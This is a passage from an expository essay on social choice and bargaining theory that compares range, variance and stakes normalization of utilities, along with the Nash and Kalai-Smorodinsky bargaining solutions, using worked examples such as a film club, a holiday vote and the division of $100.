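| Karl | √x | $25,000 | 1.12 |
| Moira | x to the power 0.2 | $3,125 | 0.72 |

All three utilities run from 0 to 1. If everyone has $20,000 and there is one dollar to spare, it goes to Karl, who is more risk-averse than Jill. But Moira, who is more risk-averse than either of them, comes last. At $10,000 each, both Karl and Moira come ahead of Jill. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this odd because greater risk aversion ought to affect a person's priority in some systematic way. The ceiling on income is also arbitrary. Raising it to $200,000 puts Moira ahead of Jill at an income of $20,000, and with no ceiling there may be no best outcome to assign a 1 to.

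### Exaggerated reports

All of this assumes we know what people want. If we have to ask them, the obvious method is range voting, in which every voter scores each option from 0 to 1 and the option with the highest total wins. If voters are honest and use the whole scale, this is relative utilitarianism. Here are the honest scores of three friends choosing a holiday.

| Voter | Coast | Hills | City |
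|---|---|---|---|
| Inge | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Paul | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rosa | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| **Total** | 1.8 | **2.0** | 1.5 |

The hills win, but Inge prefers the coast. If she lowers her score for the hills from 0.7 to 0, their total falls to 1.3 and the coast wins with 1.8. Paul, who hates the coast, can respond by raising his score for the city from 0.5 to 1, and the city wins with 2.0. The city is Inge's worst outcome, so she raises her score for the hills to 1, and they win again with 2.3. Rosa then gives 1 to both the coast and the city and 0 to the hills. Every score is now 0 or 1, each place has a total of 2, and the ballots no longer contain the information that made the hills the best choice.

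A voter who knows the other voters' totals can always find a ballot of only 0s and 1s that does at least as well as the honest one. Giving 1 to the option that would win with the honest ballot and 0 to everything else keeps that option the winner, because its lead over each rival cannot shrink. Sometimes, as for Inge, a different ballot of 0s and 1s does better than the honest one. In a large election nobody knows the totals, but a similar incentive remains. The chance that one ballot tips a close contest between two options is roughly proportional to the gap between the scores it gives them. The expected benefit of raising an option's score is therefore nearly linear in that score, so the best score is at one end of the scale.

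This counts against range voting as a way of collecting preferences, but it doesn't show that relative utilitarianism is the wrong standard for preferences we already know.

Aziz nevertheless gives several reasons for normalizing reports. If there were no limit on the numbers, anybody could win by writing down larger ones, and a person who reported the highest utility for every item would receive every item. Normalization still lets people misreport their utilities for the options between their best and worst, as Inge did, but it limits how far they can outweigh everyone else. It also gives each voter something like one vote. Sometimes the numbers have a natural limit, for example when a score of 0.7 means that someone is 70% sure of liking an item.

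Other reasons are more technical. Computer scientists often judge a voting method by the share of the highest possible total that it is sure to achieve, and they have little hope of guaranteeing a reasonable share if utilities are unlimited. Aziz admits that this reason is somewhat self-serving but draws a better one from it. Suppose that all utilities are positive or zero and that a method achieves 80% of the highest normalized total. Then no other available outcome could give every person at least 1.25 times as much utility and someone even more, because its total would exceed the maximum. This guarantee compares each person only with themselves, so it still holds if we multiply anyone's utilities by any positive number. But the same proof works for every set of positive weights, so it supports dividing by the standard deviation just as much as dividing by the range.

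## Why equalise variance instead?

Range normalization sets each person's scale using only their best and worst options. The main defence of a scale that uses every option is *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, in which William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue for equalizing variance. They write mostly about one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in each theory, and each theory scores the options by the strength of the reasons for choosing them. The person multiplies each theory's scores by its credence, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum with theories in place of people and credences in place of weights, so they think their arguments also apply to people's utilities.

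The case for equalising variance rests on a principle of equal say: theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. A scheme can easily violate this by accident. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. If we scale the two so that they agree about worlds with one inhabitant, the total view will win almost every decision about population, because it has billions of times as much at stake in a world of billions. If we scale them to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view wins instead.

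A theory can also determine what someone should do even if they are almost certain it is false. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the other 0.0001% to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life has the same value on both views, telling a lie is as bad in expectation as losing 10⁹⁴ lives, so this person shouldn't lie even to save everyone on Earth.

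One might reply that some theories have more at stake than others. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) accept this wherever there is a fact about how two theories compare. They write that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so they apply equal say only to theories that are truly incomparable. Their worry about treating theories as owed fairness doesn't arise when the scores belong to people, though equal say may still not be neutral among people.

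### Four shapes of preference

The first arguments for variance are cases. They use four kinds of utility function, here with ten options each:

| Shape | Utilities | Range | Best minus mean | Mean minus worst | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-heavy | nine options at 10, one at 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Bottom-heavy | one at 10, nine at 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Bipolar | five at 10, five at 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
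| Outlier | one at 10, eight at 5, one at 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 |

A larger number in the table means that each unit counts for less.

Top-heavy and bottom-heavy functions are mirror images. A person with a top-heavy function finds nearly every option fine and dreads one, while a person with a bottom-heavy function longs for one option and finds the rest equally poor. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that equal say requires treating the two alike. With ten options, normalising by best minus mean gives each of the top-heavy person's units nine times the weight of the other's, and normalising by mean minus worst does the reverse. Normalising by the range or the standard deviation gives their units equal weight.

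However, the lopsided result is what we should expect if equal say means an equal gain from getting one's way. Someone who likes nine options out of ten gains little by choosing for themselves instead of at random, and best minus mean compensates for that. So the case counts against these two schemes only if we already think influence should not depend on whether a person's strong feelings are about good options or bad ones.

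The other two shapes are a problem for range normalization. A bipolar function has two clusters of options, as when a moral theory permits some acts, forbids the others and draws no finer distinctions. An outlier function puts most options close together and a few very far away. Range normalization scales both to the same range, but two randomly chosen options are usually much further apart on the bipolar function, so it has more influence over ordinary decisions.

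In one example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong, and 99% credence in a utilitarian theory on which no outcome is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as going from the best possible outcome to the worst is on the utilitarian theory.

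Suppose the family has four people and the utilitarian scale is about 20 billion lives long. Saving them is then worth 4 divided by 20 billion, or 0.0000000002, while lying loses 1% of a whole scale, or 0.01. The lie counts 50 million times as much as the four lives, so Sophie must not lie. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that she still shouldn't lie if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%. They call this incredible and reject range normalization because of it.

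Variance normalization moves Sophie's answer in the right direction, but perhaps not far enough. If the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, a forbidden act is two standard deviations worse than a permitted one, so at 1% credence in that theory, lying lowers the combined score by 0.02. Saving four lives outweighs that only if the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores is below about 200 lives. If just one option in a million is at one of the ten-billion-life extremes, the standard deviation is at least 10 million lives, and under variance normalization Sophie should still let the murderer have her family. How common such extremes are depends on which options we include. The example is a good objection to normalizing by the range, but it doesn't show that normalizing by variance gives the answer most people want.

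### Distance from indifference

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge that cases can't settle the matter, and they offer two formal versions of equal say. According to *Moral Uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt first proved the results behind both versions in an unpublished paper on combining preferences.

The first argument starts from a function that gives every option the same score and so has no influence. Multiplying any other function by 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001 brings it closer to such a function and reduces its influence. So we might measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest function that scores all options equally.

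With two options, we can draw this. Each function is a point on a graph, with its score for A on one axis and its score for B on the other. The functions that score A and B equally form a diagonal line. The closest point on that line, measured with a ruler, has both coordinates equal to the function's mean. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use these three theories:

| Theory | A | B | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance to the line |
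|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | −4 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 3.54 |
| T2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| T3 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.12 |

For T1, both scores are 2.5 away from the mean, so the distance is √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.54. The article mistakenly equates this distance with the standard deviation, which averages the squared gaps before taking the root. The distance adds them without averaging, so it is larger by a factor of √2, or √n with n options. This factor is the same for every function because they all cover the same options, so equalizing the distances still equalizes the variances.

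Dividing each theory's scores by its standard deviation turns T1 into (−1.6, 0.4), T2 into (6, 8) and T3 into (2.67, 0.67). T1 and T3 rank the two options in opposite order. With the original numbers, T1 would outweigh T3 because the gap between its scores is 5 and T3's is 3. After scaling, both gaps are 2, so they tie.

T2's gap is now 2 as well. When there are only two options, variance and range normalization both give every theory the same gap, so the side with more credence always wins. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, bases an objection on this. Suppose you have equal credence in theories X and Y and are about to read an argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6. If it favours X, you will choose between a risky option, worth 5 according to X and 1 according to Y, and a safe option, worth 4 according to both. If it favours Y, you will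 face the same choice with the two theories' scores for the risky option swapped.

Variance normalization tells you to take the risky option whichever theory the argument favours, because the more credible theory ranks it higher. But if X is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour X, so the expected value of this plan according to X is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always taking the safe option is worth 4. The same calculation holds for Y, so the plan is worse according to both theories, and showing this doesn't require comparing their units. Range normalization has the same problem. Measuring the spread over both choices together would avoid it, but then, as Gustafsson objects, what you ought to do would depend on options that are no longer available.

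The argument from distance has a gap of its own, because there are other ways to measure distance. Take the function that scores three options 0, 0 and 3:

- Ordinary distance, which mathematicians call Euclidean, squares the gaps. The nearest uniform function scores everything at the mean, 1, and the distance is √(1 + 1 + 4) = 2.45. Equalizing this gives variance normalization.
- If we add up the absolute gaps instead, the nearest uniform function scores everything at the median, 0, and the distance is 3. Equalizing this gives the mean absolute deviation from the median.
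- If only the largest gap counts, the nearest uniform function lies halfway between best and worst, at 1.5, and the distance is 1.5, which is half the range. Equalizing this gives range normalization.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord explain the argument by imagining that every theory starts out indifferent, with the same credit to spend on moving its scores. The distance measure determines how much credit each move uses. Suppose that hundreds of options sit at 0, and compare raising one option by 3 with raising three options by 1 each. If we add up absolute gaps, both use the same amount of credit. With Euclidean distance, the single large move uses about 1.7 times as much as the three small ones, and if only the largest gap counts, it uses three times as much. The idea of equal influence doesn't determine which of these measures is fair.

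They concede that Euclidean distance is "not obviously correct", but mention that it alone treats all directions in the space of functions equally, which makes the geometry especially well-behaved. This is a good reason for a mathematician to like it, but it would give a group reason to use it only if the directions meant something to the group, and most of them are odd mixtures of many options. The argument from distance excludes best minus mean and mean minus worst, but still allows infinitely many other measures, including the range.

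### The chance of tipping a decision

The article's second version of equal say comes from the study of elections. A person's voting power is the chance that their vote decides the result, if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Theories have credences instead of votes, so the equivalent question is what happens when a theory gains a tiny amount of credence and we know nothing about how the rest is divided. This is like adding one voter to a huge electorate without knowing how anyone else will vote.

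Suppose that, after normalization, a new voter scores A 4 points above B. This changes the winner from B to A only if B was ahead by less than 4. A voter who scores A 1 point above B can overturn only leads of less than 1. With very many voters, a lead of between 3 and 4 points is about as likely as a lead of between 0 and 1, so the first voter is four times as likely to change the winner. Close three-way contests are rare enough to ignore. Since we don't know which two options will be in front, we average over all pairs, and a voter's chance of changing the winner is proportional to the average gap between their scores for two options. Giving everyone the same chance therefore requires equalizing the mean absolute difference.

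Variance matters when we also count how much the voter gains. The first voter is four times as likely to tip the contest between A and B and gains four times as much by doing so, so their expected gain is 16 times as large. Expected gain is proportional to the square of the gap between the two options. With n options, the average squared gap between two different options is always 2n/(n − 1) times the variance, so equalizing variance gives everyone the same expected gain.

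The two versions conflict. If we scale the bipolar and outlier functions from the earlier table to the same variance, the bipolar voter tips the decision about 24% more often, but the outlier voter gains more when it does, so their expected gains are equal. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to count the gains because, under a utilitarian theory, a decision about a pinprick matters far less than one about a million deaths.

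That seems right for a single theory or person. But comparing two people's gains requires a common unit, which is what we were looking for in the first place. The article measures the gains on the same normalized scale that the group uses to decide, and proves that only variance normalization makes them equal on its own scale. The result is consistent, but it doesn't rule out that a gain of 1 on this scale matters far more to one person than to another.

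The proof also assumes that nobody knows anything about which options the others will favour, whereas real groups usually know a good deal. In Ann and Ben's decision, three of the six options could never win, but all six affected the variance, and Ben's weight was 1.38. If we count only the three possible winners, his weight falls to 1.05, and Q wins instead of R. It is also unclear how a newcomer's influence over a large group of strangers is relevant to a decision that two people are making together.

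MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively favour variance because it is the only measure that both arguments can support. The distance argument can also lead to the range or the deviation from the median, and the voting power argument can also lead to the mean absolute difference. The overlap supports variance, but less than it might seem, because each argument needs a separate choice to reach it: squaring the distances in the first, and multiplying the chance of tipping a decision by the gain in the second.

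### One film out of 101

A film club has 101 films to choose from. Vera loves one of them and is indifferent among the other 100. Otto likes 50 films equally and dislikes the other 51 equally, including Vera's favourite. We can assign each person a utility of 1 for the films they like and 0 for the rest.

Vera's mean is 1/101 and her standard deviation is 10/101, or 0.099, so the gap between her favourite and every other film is 10.1 standard deviations. Otto's standard deviation is almost exactly 0.5, so his gap is about 2. Under variance normalization, Vera's wish to see her film therefore counts about as much as the opposed wishes of five people like Otto. If the club consists of Vera and five people with exactly Otto's tastes, it watches Vera's film, which gets 10.1 points, while each of the 50 films the others like gets 10.0.

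A defender of equal say can explain this by pointing out that Vera has a preference in only 100 of the 5,050 possible pairs of films, while Otto has one in 2,550. Vera therefore gets more influence over fewer choices. If we square each person's gap and multiply by the number of pairs in which they have a preference, both come to 10,201, which is the equality described in the voting argument. A club that met hundreds of times, with a different pair of films on offer each week, might find the arrangement quite fair.

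But the equality holds on average over contests that will mostly never take place. This club is choosing one film, and Vera's favourite is on the list. Range normalization gives Vera and Otto each a gap of 1, so Vera loses by five to one. The other measures of spread favour her even more than variance does, so they are more open to the objection that she has too much influence. Her gap is 25.5 times Otto's with the mean absolute difference and 50 times with the deviation from the median.

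Her advantage also grows with the number of films. With 10,001 films, her gap would be 100 standard deviations, while Otto's would still be 2 if he liked half of them. Hatred has the same effect as love, so someone who objects to a single film and doesn't care about the others gets a near-veto. We might welcome this if the film mocks that person's religion, but not if they object to the lead actor's haircut, even though the utilities are the same in both cases.

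The film club also makes Sophie's position worse. If the absolutist theory forbids one option in 101 instead of half of them, breaking its rule is 10.1 standard deviations worse than obeying it, instead of 2. The fewer options such a theory forbids, the more weight its prohibition gets, which is awkward for a scheme whose supporters want to keep fanatical theories from dominating decisions.

### Exaggeration with a fixed spread

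People, unlike moral theories, can lie about their scores. Every scheme that divides by a measure of size gives the protection against inflated numbers that Aziz describes, but some supporters of variance normalization claim that it has further advantages. In range voting, Inge and her friends ended up scoring everything 0 or 1. With variance normalization, pushing scores to the extremes increases their spread, so the scheme shrinks the whole ballot to compensate.

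The claim is correct under one condition. Let u be a voter's true utilities and v the scores on the ballot, and suppose the voter thinks that every pair of options is equally likely to be the close contest. The ballot's expected benefit is then proportional to the sum, over all pairs x and y, of

(u(x) − u(y)) × (v(x) − v(y)).

The first factor is what the voter gains if x beats y, and the second determines the chance of making that happen. Among all ballots with the same variance, this sum is largest when v is a positive affine transformation of u, meaning the ballot is honest. Range voting limits each score separately instead of the variance, so its best ballots consist of 0s and 1s.

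Inge, however, knew how the others would vote. Under variance normalization, the three friends' honest scores give the hills a narrow win with 0.18, against 0.15 for the coast and −0.33 for the city. Inge prefers the coast. If she again lowers her score for the hills from 0.7 to 0, the coast wins with 0.53, against 0.31 for the city and −0.84 for the hills, even though the scheme rescales her dishonest scores.

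The incentive can be stronger than under range voting. Suppose Otto learns that the contest is between Vera's film and one of the 50 he likes. He can give that film a high score, Vera's an equally low one, and put the other 99 exactly in the middle. The gap between the two films on his normalized ballot is now 14.2 standard deviations, about seven times what it was when he was honest, and he can defeat Vera on his own. Under range voting, his honest ballot already had the largest possible gap. Variance normalization thus gives voters who know the front-runners more influence than those who score all 101 options honestly.

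We could repair the proof by giving likely contenders more weight in the variance, but everyone would then have to agree on how likely each contender was. Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting methods, has warned strongly against variance normalization because voters' beliefs about this differ so much in practice. Quinn also suspects, with only about 70% confidence, that quadratic voting, a close relative in which the cost of a vote rises with the square of its strength, is no better than other methods at resisting organized factions and may be worse. When voters are strategic, range voting at least turns into approval voting, a respectable method in which people mark each option as acceptable or not.

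A last objection applies even if everybody is honest. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of how agents with different values might reach a compromise, accepts that variance normalization gives equal voting power but does not adopt it, because it can leave one party worse off than with no compromise. For example, variance normalization selects R, which gives Ann 4 instead of the 8 she has under the default, so she will refuse the arrangement if she is free to.

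## What if the scale follows what each person stands to gain?

People who are free to walk away will compare any proposal with what happens if they do, which is a reason to measure utility from that default when a scheme needs their consent. Stakes normalization measures from the default and scales each person's utility so that the difference in utility between the default and their favourite outcome is the same for everyone.

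### From the default to full control

The researcher Stuart Armstrong develops this idea for two parties in *Gains from trade* and calls it the mutual worth bargaining solution. He argues that each party to a trade is really offering influence over its own decisions. If two parties put their utility functions on a common scale and both maximize the sum, each makes its choices partly for the other's benefit. Armstrong bases the scale on how much that influence is worth to the party receiving it. Each party's utility is set to 0 at the default and 1 at the outcome it would get if it completely controlled the other's decisions.

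His example is a meeting between a galactic republic and a slug that may own one leaf. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that both care only about leaves and value every leaf equally, and that the republic already has a million. Control over the slug would bring the republic one more leaf, while control over the republic would bring the slug a million. Scaling sets both gains to 1, so a leaf counts for 1 on the republic's scale and 0.000001 on the slug's. The total is therefore largest when the slug's leaf goes to the republic.

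Armstrong wants the weights to be this lopsided. If the slug's wishes counted as much as the republic's, a large part of the galaxy's production would go to the slug, and the republic would never agree. He adds that the republic stands for countless individuals, so it would be odd to count it as one party among two. That is a good reason to give the republic more weight, but it has nothing to do with the default, since a lone tyrant with the same fleets would get the same weight.

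The republic, like Ann, gets a large weight because it does so well under the default that it has little left to gain. Power is one possible reason for having little to gain, and modest wants are another, as a commenter under the essay showed with an example like this one. Leo and Mia own $100 each. Leo values every dollar equally. Mia values her first $100 as Leo does, the next $90 at a ninth as much per dollar, and anything beyond that at nothing. Full control of the money would gain Leo 100 units and Mia only 10, so the rule counts each of her units as ten of his. Each of her next $90 then counts for 10/9 as much as it would for Leo, and the rule gives Mia $190 of their $200. Although the two started out equally powerful, nearly all the money goes to the one who has less use for it. A slug that hardly cares about anything except its own leaf would get a large weight for the same reason.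 If everybody bargained like this, it would be an advantage to stop caring about things one can't affect.

A small difference in starting wealth can also determine who gets all the money. Suppose Leo has $1,000, Mia has $1,100, and both value every dollar equally. Leo could gain $1,100 from full control and Mia only $1,000, so her dollars count slightly more and she gets all $2,100. Now suppose that before they meet, someone offers Mia $50 and Leo $250. Both would start out richer, but Mia should refuse, because Leo would then have $1,250 to her $1,150 and the rule would give him everything.

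Armstrong accepts these calculations but replies that any rule that maximizes a sum picks an outcome at one end when the possible outcomes lie on a straight line, and that real preferences rarely produce long straight lines. He also shows that the richer party doesn't always win. The money can go to Leo if losing everything is bad enough for him compared with what he could gain, and less bad for Mia by the same comparison. These replies make the rule look less extreme, but they weaken the claim that it measures power.

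Mutual worth bargaining doesn't even guarantee that each party does at least as well as under the default, which was what made the default attractive. An outcome that scores 0.5 for one party and −0.25 for the other beats the default, because its total is 0.25 and the default's is 0, but it leaves the second party worse off. The winning total is never below 0 and neither party can score above 1, so neither can score below −1. This means that neither can lose more, on their own scale, than they might have gained.

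Armstrong defends mutual worth bargaining by arguing that the losses even out. Suppose one rule gives each side the same score h, while mutual worth bargaining gives one side x and the other y. If you are equally likely to be on either side, you can expect h under the first rule and (x + y)/2 under the second, which is at least as much because mutual worth bargaining maximizes the total. But x and y are on different scales. A score of 1 might mean a leaf when you are the stronger party and a galaxy when you are the weaker one, so the average of x and y doesn't tell you how well you can expect to do. Most people also have a fair idea which side they will usually be on.

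### A random choice and a random dictator

Some groups have no default, or can't agree on one. They could instead use an option picked at random, which turns stakes normalization into best minus mean. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong explains that he once liked this measure most because someone with a utility function is, in a sense, trying to move the outcome from random to best.

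The weakness is that the average depends on how we list the options. Suppose one friend wants to go to the beach and another to the hills, and each gives their favourite 1 and the other place 0. Both means are 0.5, so the friends have equal weight. If we then list the beach twice, once by the early train and once by the late one, the beach lover's mean rises to 2/3 and the hill walker's falls to 1/3, even though neither friend cares which train they take. Their gaps are now 1/3 and 2/3, so the beach lover has twice the weight and wins.

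In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong replaces the random option with a random dictator. Imagine drawing one member of the group by lot and letting that person choose. If xⱼ is person j's favourite option and there are n people, person i's size is

N(uᵢ) = uᵢ(xᵢ) − [uᵢ(x₁) + uᵢ(x₂) + … + uᵢ(xₙ)] / n,

which is the gain from choosing for oneself instead of leaving it to the lottery. Listing the beach twice makes no difference, since one friend would still choose the beach and the other the hills. Options that nobody would ever choose drop out of the calculation too.

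The lottery only sets the scale, so the group can still choose a compromise that no dictator would pick. Suppose each of n people rates a different favourite at 1, the same second choice at 0.5, and everything else at 0. They all have the same N, so the totals are proportional to n/2 for the second choice and 1 for each favourite. The second choice therefore wins whenever there are more than two people.

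But this scale counts majorities twice. Ten friends are choosing a restaurant:

| | Curry | Pizza | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine friends | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| The tenth friend | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total with equal weights | 9 | 1 | **9.45** |
| Total with random-dictator weights | **90** | 1.1 | 86.5 |

With equal weights, the friends eat Thai food, which nearly everyone likes almost as much as their favourite. A random dictator would choose curry nine times out of ten, so each of the nine who prefer it expects 0.9 from the lottery and has a gap of only 0.1. The tenth friend expects 0.1 and has a gap of 0.9. Each of the nine therefore gets nine times the tenth friend's weight, so together they outweigh the tenth friend by 81 to 1 and the group eats curry. Armstrong considered several repairs, but in each one a tiny change in the inputs could make the weights jump.

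### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

The economics of bargaining has a much older way of using the default. John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), started from utility functions with no natural zero or unit, like the ones here. His solution is the outcome that makes the product of everyone's gains over the default as large as possible. For two people with default utilities d₁ and d₂, that means maximizing

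(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

This doesn't need a common unit. Replace u₁ by a·u₁ + b, with a greater than zero. The first person's default utility becomes a·d₁ + b, so their gain becomes

(a·u₁ + b) − (a·d₁ + b) = a·(u₁ − d₁).

The constant b has cancelled, and the factor a multiplies the product for every option alike, so the same option still comes first.

Subtracting the default is essential. Suppose option X gives two people utilities of 3 and 1, and option Y gives them 1 and 2. If we multiply the utilities, X wins by 3 to 2. If we first add 10 to all the first person's utilities, which doesn't change that person's preferences, Y wins by 22 to 13. A product of utilities is meaningless until we choose a zero for each person, and Nash uses each person's utility from the default.

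The product still gives people relative weights, though it hides them. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two gains at Nash's solution. A small further change in the two utilities raises the product only if

(change in u₁)/g₁ + (change in u₂)/g₂

is positive. At the solution no available change can do this, so if gambles are allowed, Nash's solution also maximizes u₁/g₁ + u₂/g₂. This is a normalized sum in which each person's size is what they gain from the agreement itself. We can't work out the weights first and then find the best option, because each depends on the other. As with Armstrong's lottery, one person's scale depends on what the others want.

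Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule for two people. Each person's maximum gain is the most they could gain without leaving the other below the default. Under the rule, both people get the same fraction of their maximum gain, and that fraction is as large as possible. The rule needs no common unit either, because changing a person's units doesn't change the fraction.

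Peitler and Schlag compare the two with stakes normalization in an example that we can read as Hal and Iris dividing $100. If they can't agree, neither gets anything. Hal's utility is his share of the money. Iris's is her share to the power 0.4, so her first $18 gives her half the utility she would get from the full $100.

| Rule | Hal gets | Iris gets | Hal's utility | Iris's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
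| Stakes normalization (largest sum) | $78 | $22 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Nash (largest product) | $71 | $29 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky (equal fractions) | $65 | $35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

All three give Hal more money, because Iris gets most of her benefit from a small amount. The sum gives him the most, since it depends only on total utility. A better default for Hal raises his share further. If he would get $40 without an agreement and Iris still nothing, Nash's solution gives her only $17. So this rule reflects existing advantages too, and it would reward Hal for any credible threat that lowered what Iris could expect without a deal.

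*Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) lists the four axioms Nash used to support his rule: changing the units or zeros of the utilities makes no difference, the rule treats the players symmetrically, no other available outcome is better for everybody, and the rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. In bargaining theory, this last condition means that removing options other than the chosen one doesn't change the choice. Arrow's condition of the same name is different. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with monotonicity. Roughly, if new options let Iris have more at every level of utility for Hal, and Hal's maximum stays the same, Iris must not end up with less. Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that, among solutions that meet the other conditions, Nash's is the only one that satisfies independence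 and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that satisfies monotonicity.

The two rules respond differently if Iris's share is capped at $50. Nash's $29 is still available, so his solution doesn't change. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the cap lowers the most Iris could get, which reduces her share from $35 to $25 even though it was already below $50. That looks arbitrary if the cap was irrelevant. But Luce and Raiffa had already suggested in 1957 that a player's highest attainable utility might reasonably affect the outcome by changing what that player aspires to.

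### Why a coin toss is a problem

Mutual worth bargaining and random-dictator normalization both choose the option with the highest sum of normalized utilities. Peitler and Schlag prove that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining rules can't come from any group preference that obeys the expected-utility axioms, so neither rule fits Harsanyi's theorem.

The proof needs only one prize and two people. If the first person gets the prize, the utilities are 1 and 0. If the second gets it, they are 0 and 1. By default, nobody gets it. Both rules select a fair coin toss, which gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so a group that followed these rules would have to prefer the toss to giving the prize to either person for certain.

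The toss and a certain award to the first person both give the first person the prize if the coin lands heads, so they differ only on tails. By the independence axiom, the group can prefer the toss to that award only if it prefers the second person to have the prize. In the same way, it can prefer the toss to a certain award to the second person only if it prefers the first person to have the prize. It can't hold both preferences, so it can't prefer the toss to both awards.

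This proof formalizes Diamond's example of the children and the toy. Peitler and Schlag acknowledge that the conflict is well known. They conclude that an arbitrator should keep the axioms and use stakes normalization, excluding any outcome that puts someone below the default. A reader who shares Diamond's doubts about the axioms can draw the opposite conclusion.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) tests Nash's rule on a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the bargainers, and the rule raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in it before multiplying. The rule is attractive because the theories' scores need no common unit. Splitting a theory also gives it no extra weight. If a theory with credence 0.6 is split into two identical theories with credence 0.3 each, the product stays the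 same, because a gain x to the power 0.3 times itself is x to the power 0.6.

A default is harder to find for theories, since they don't literally bargain and there is no actual outcome that follows when they disagree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider doing nothing, a random dictator, and the point where every theory gets its lowest score. None is clearly right, and the choice affects the answer.

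Their most serious objection is that the answer also depends on how we divide a person's decisions. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to donate $1 million to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in two theories. The donation decision matters far more under the first theory, and the killing decision matters far more under the second.

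| First theory's score, second theory's score | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Donate to help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision, with −10 as each theory's default, then under Nash's rule she should let the two die and donate to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. If she takes the decisions one at a time, each is a direct conflict between two theories with equal credence, so under the rule she should toss a coin both times, which scores 0 on average on both theories. Since nobody can treat a whole life as one decision, the rule needs a privileged way of dividing a life into decisions, which doesn't exist.

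Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that Nash's rule favours compromise in the right way. Many donors who are torn between two causes want to split their money. But if the value of each donation is proportional to its size, then under Nash's rule a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum is just as good as a split, and few of those donors would agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that adding normalized scores is better.

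### Bargaining with a liar

All of these rules rely on honest reports, and a default does little to protect them from lies. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, considers someone who knows the other party's preferences and lies about their own. Suppose two neighbours can jointly pay for a fence, a shed or a tree, and both prefer any of these to doing nothing. One wants the fence and falsely claims that a shed or a tree would be worse than nothing. A rule that protects people from falling below the default can no longer choose the shed or the tree, so they build the fence.

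The trick works for any single option that both parties prefer to the default, under both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The second rule requires some extra lying, because the liar also has to make the result look like an equal division of the benefits. Mutual worth bargaining has the same weakness, with a slightly wider range of outcomes for the liar to choose from. If both parties lie like this, they usually end up with the default, so neither gains from trade.

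In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong extends the argument to every rule that depends only on the default and the two utility functions. If the honest party would reach an outcome with some possible partner, the liar can get that outcome by pretending to be that partner. A real random dictator is the exception, since the lottery winner gets their favourite option by naming it honestly, but this gives up most of the gains from compromise. Using a random dictator only to set the scale doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Armstrong suggests finding out what the other party really wants, hiding one's own preferences, and dealing with many people at once so that no single lie works on all of them.

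### Giving more weight to people with more at stake

Stakes normalization gives extra weight to the person with the least to gain. Many people's first thought is that a fair vote should do the reverse and give the most influence to those most affected by the decision. In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang work out what this would achieve.

They begin with a housing dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over a proposal for taller buildings, which would provide more affordable homes but change the skyline. In their illustration, 10% of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, and accepting the proposal is worth 100 to each of them. The other 90% are homeowners worried about property values, and rejecting it is worth 1 to each of them. Among 100 residents, the proposal loses by 90 votes to 10, even though accepting it is worth 1,000 in total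 and rejecting it is worth 90. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stakes, the proposal wins by 1,000 to 90.

Range normalization would favour the homeowners, since with only two options it amounts to a majority vote. Stakes normalization would favour them even more. If the default is to keep the present rules, the homeowners already have their favourite outcome, and their weight grows without limit as their possible gain shrinks towards zero.

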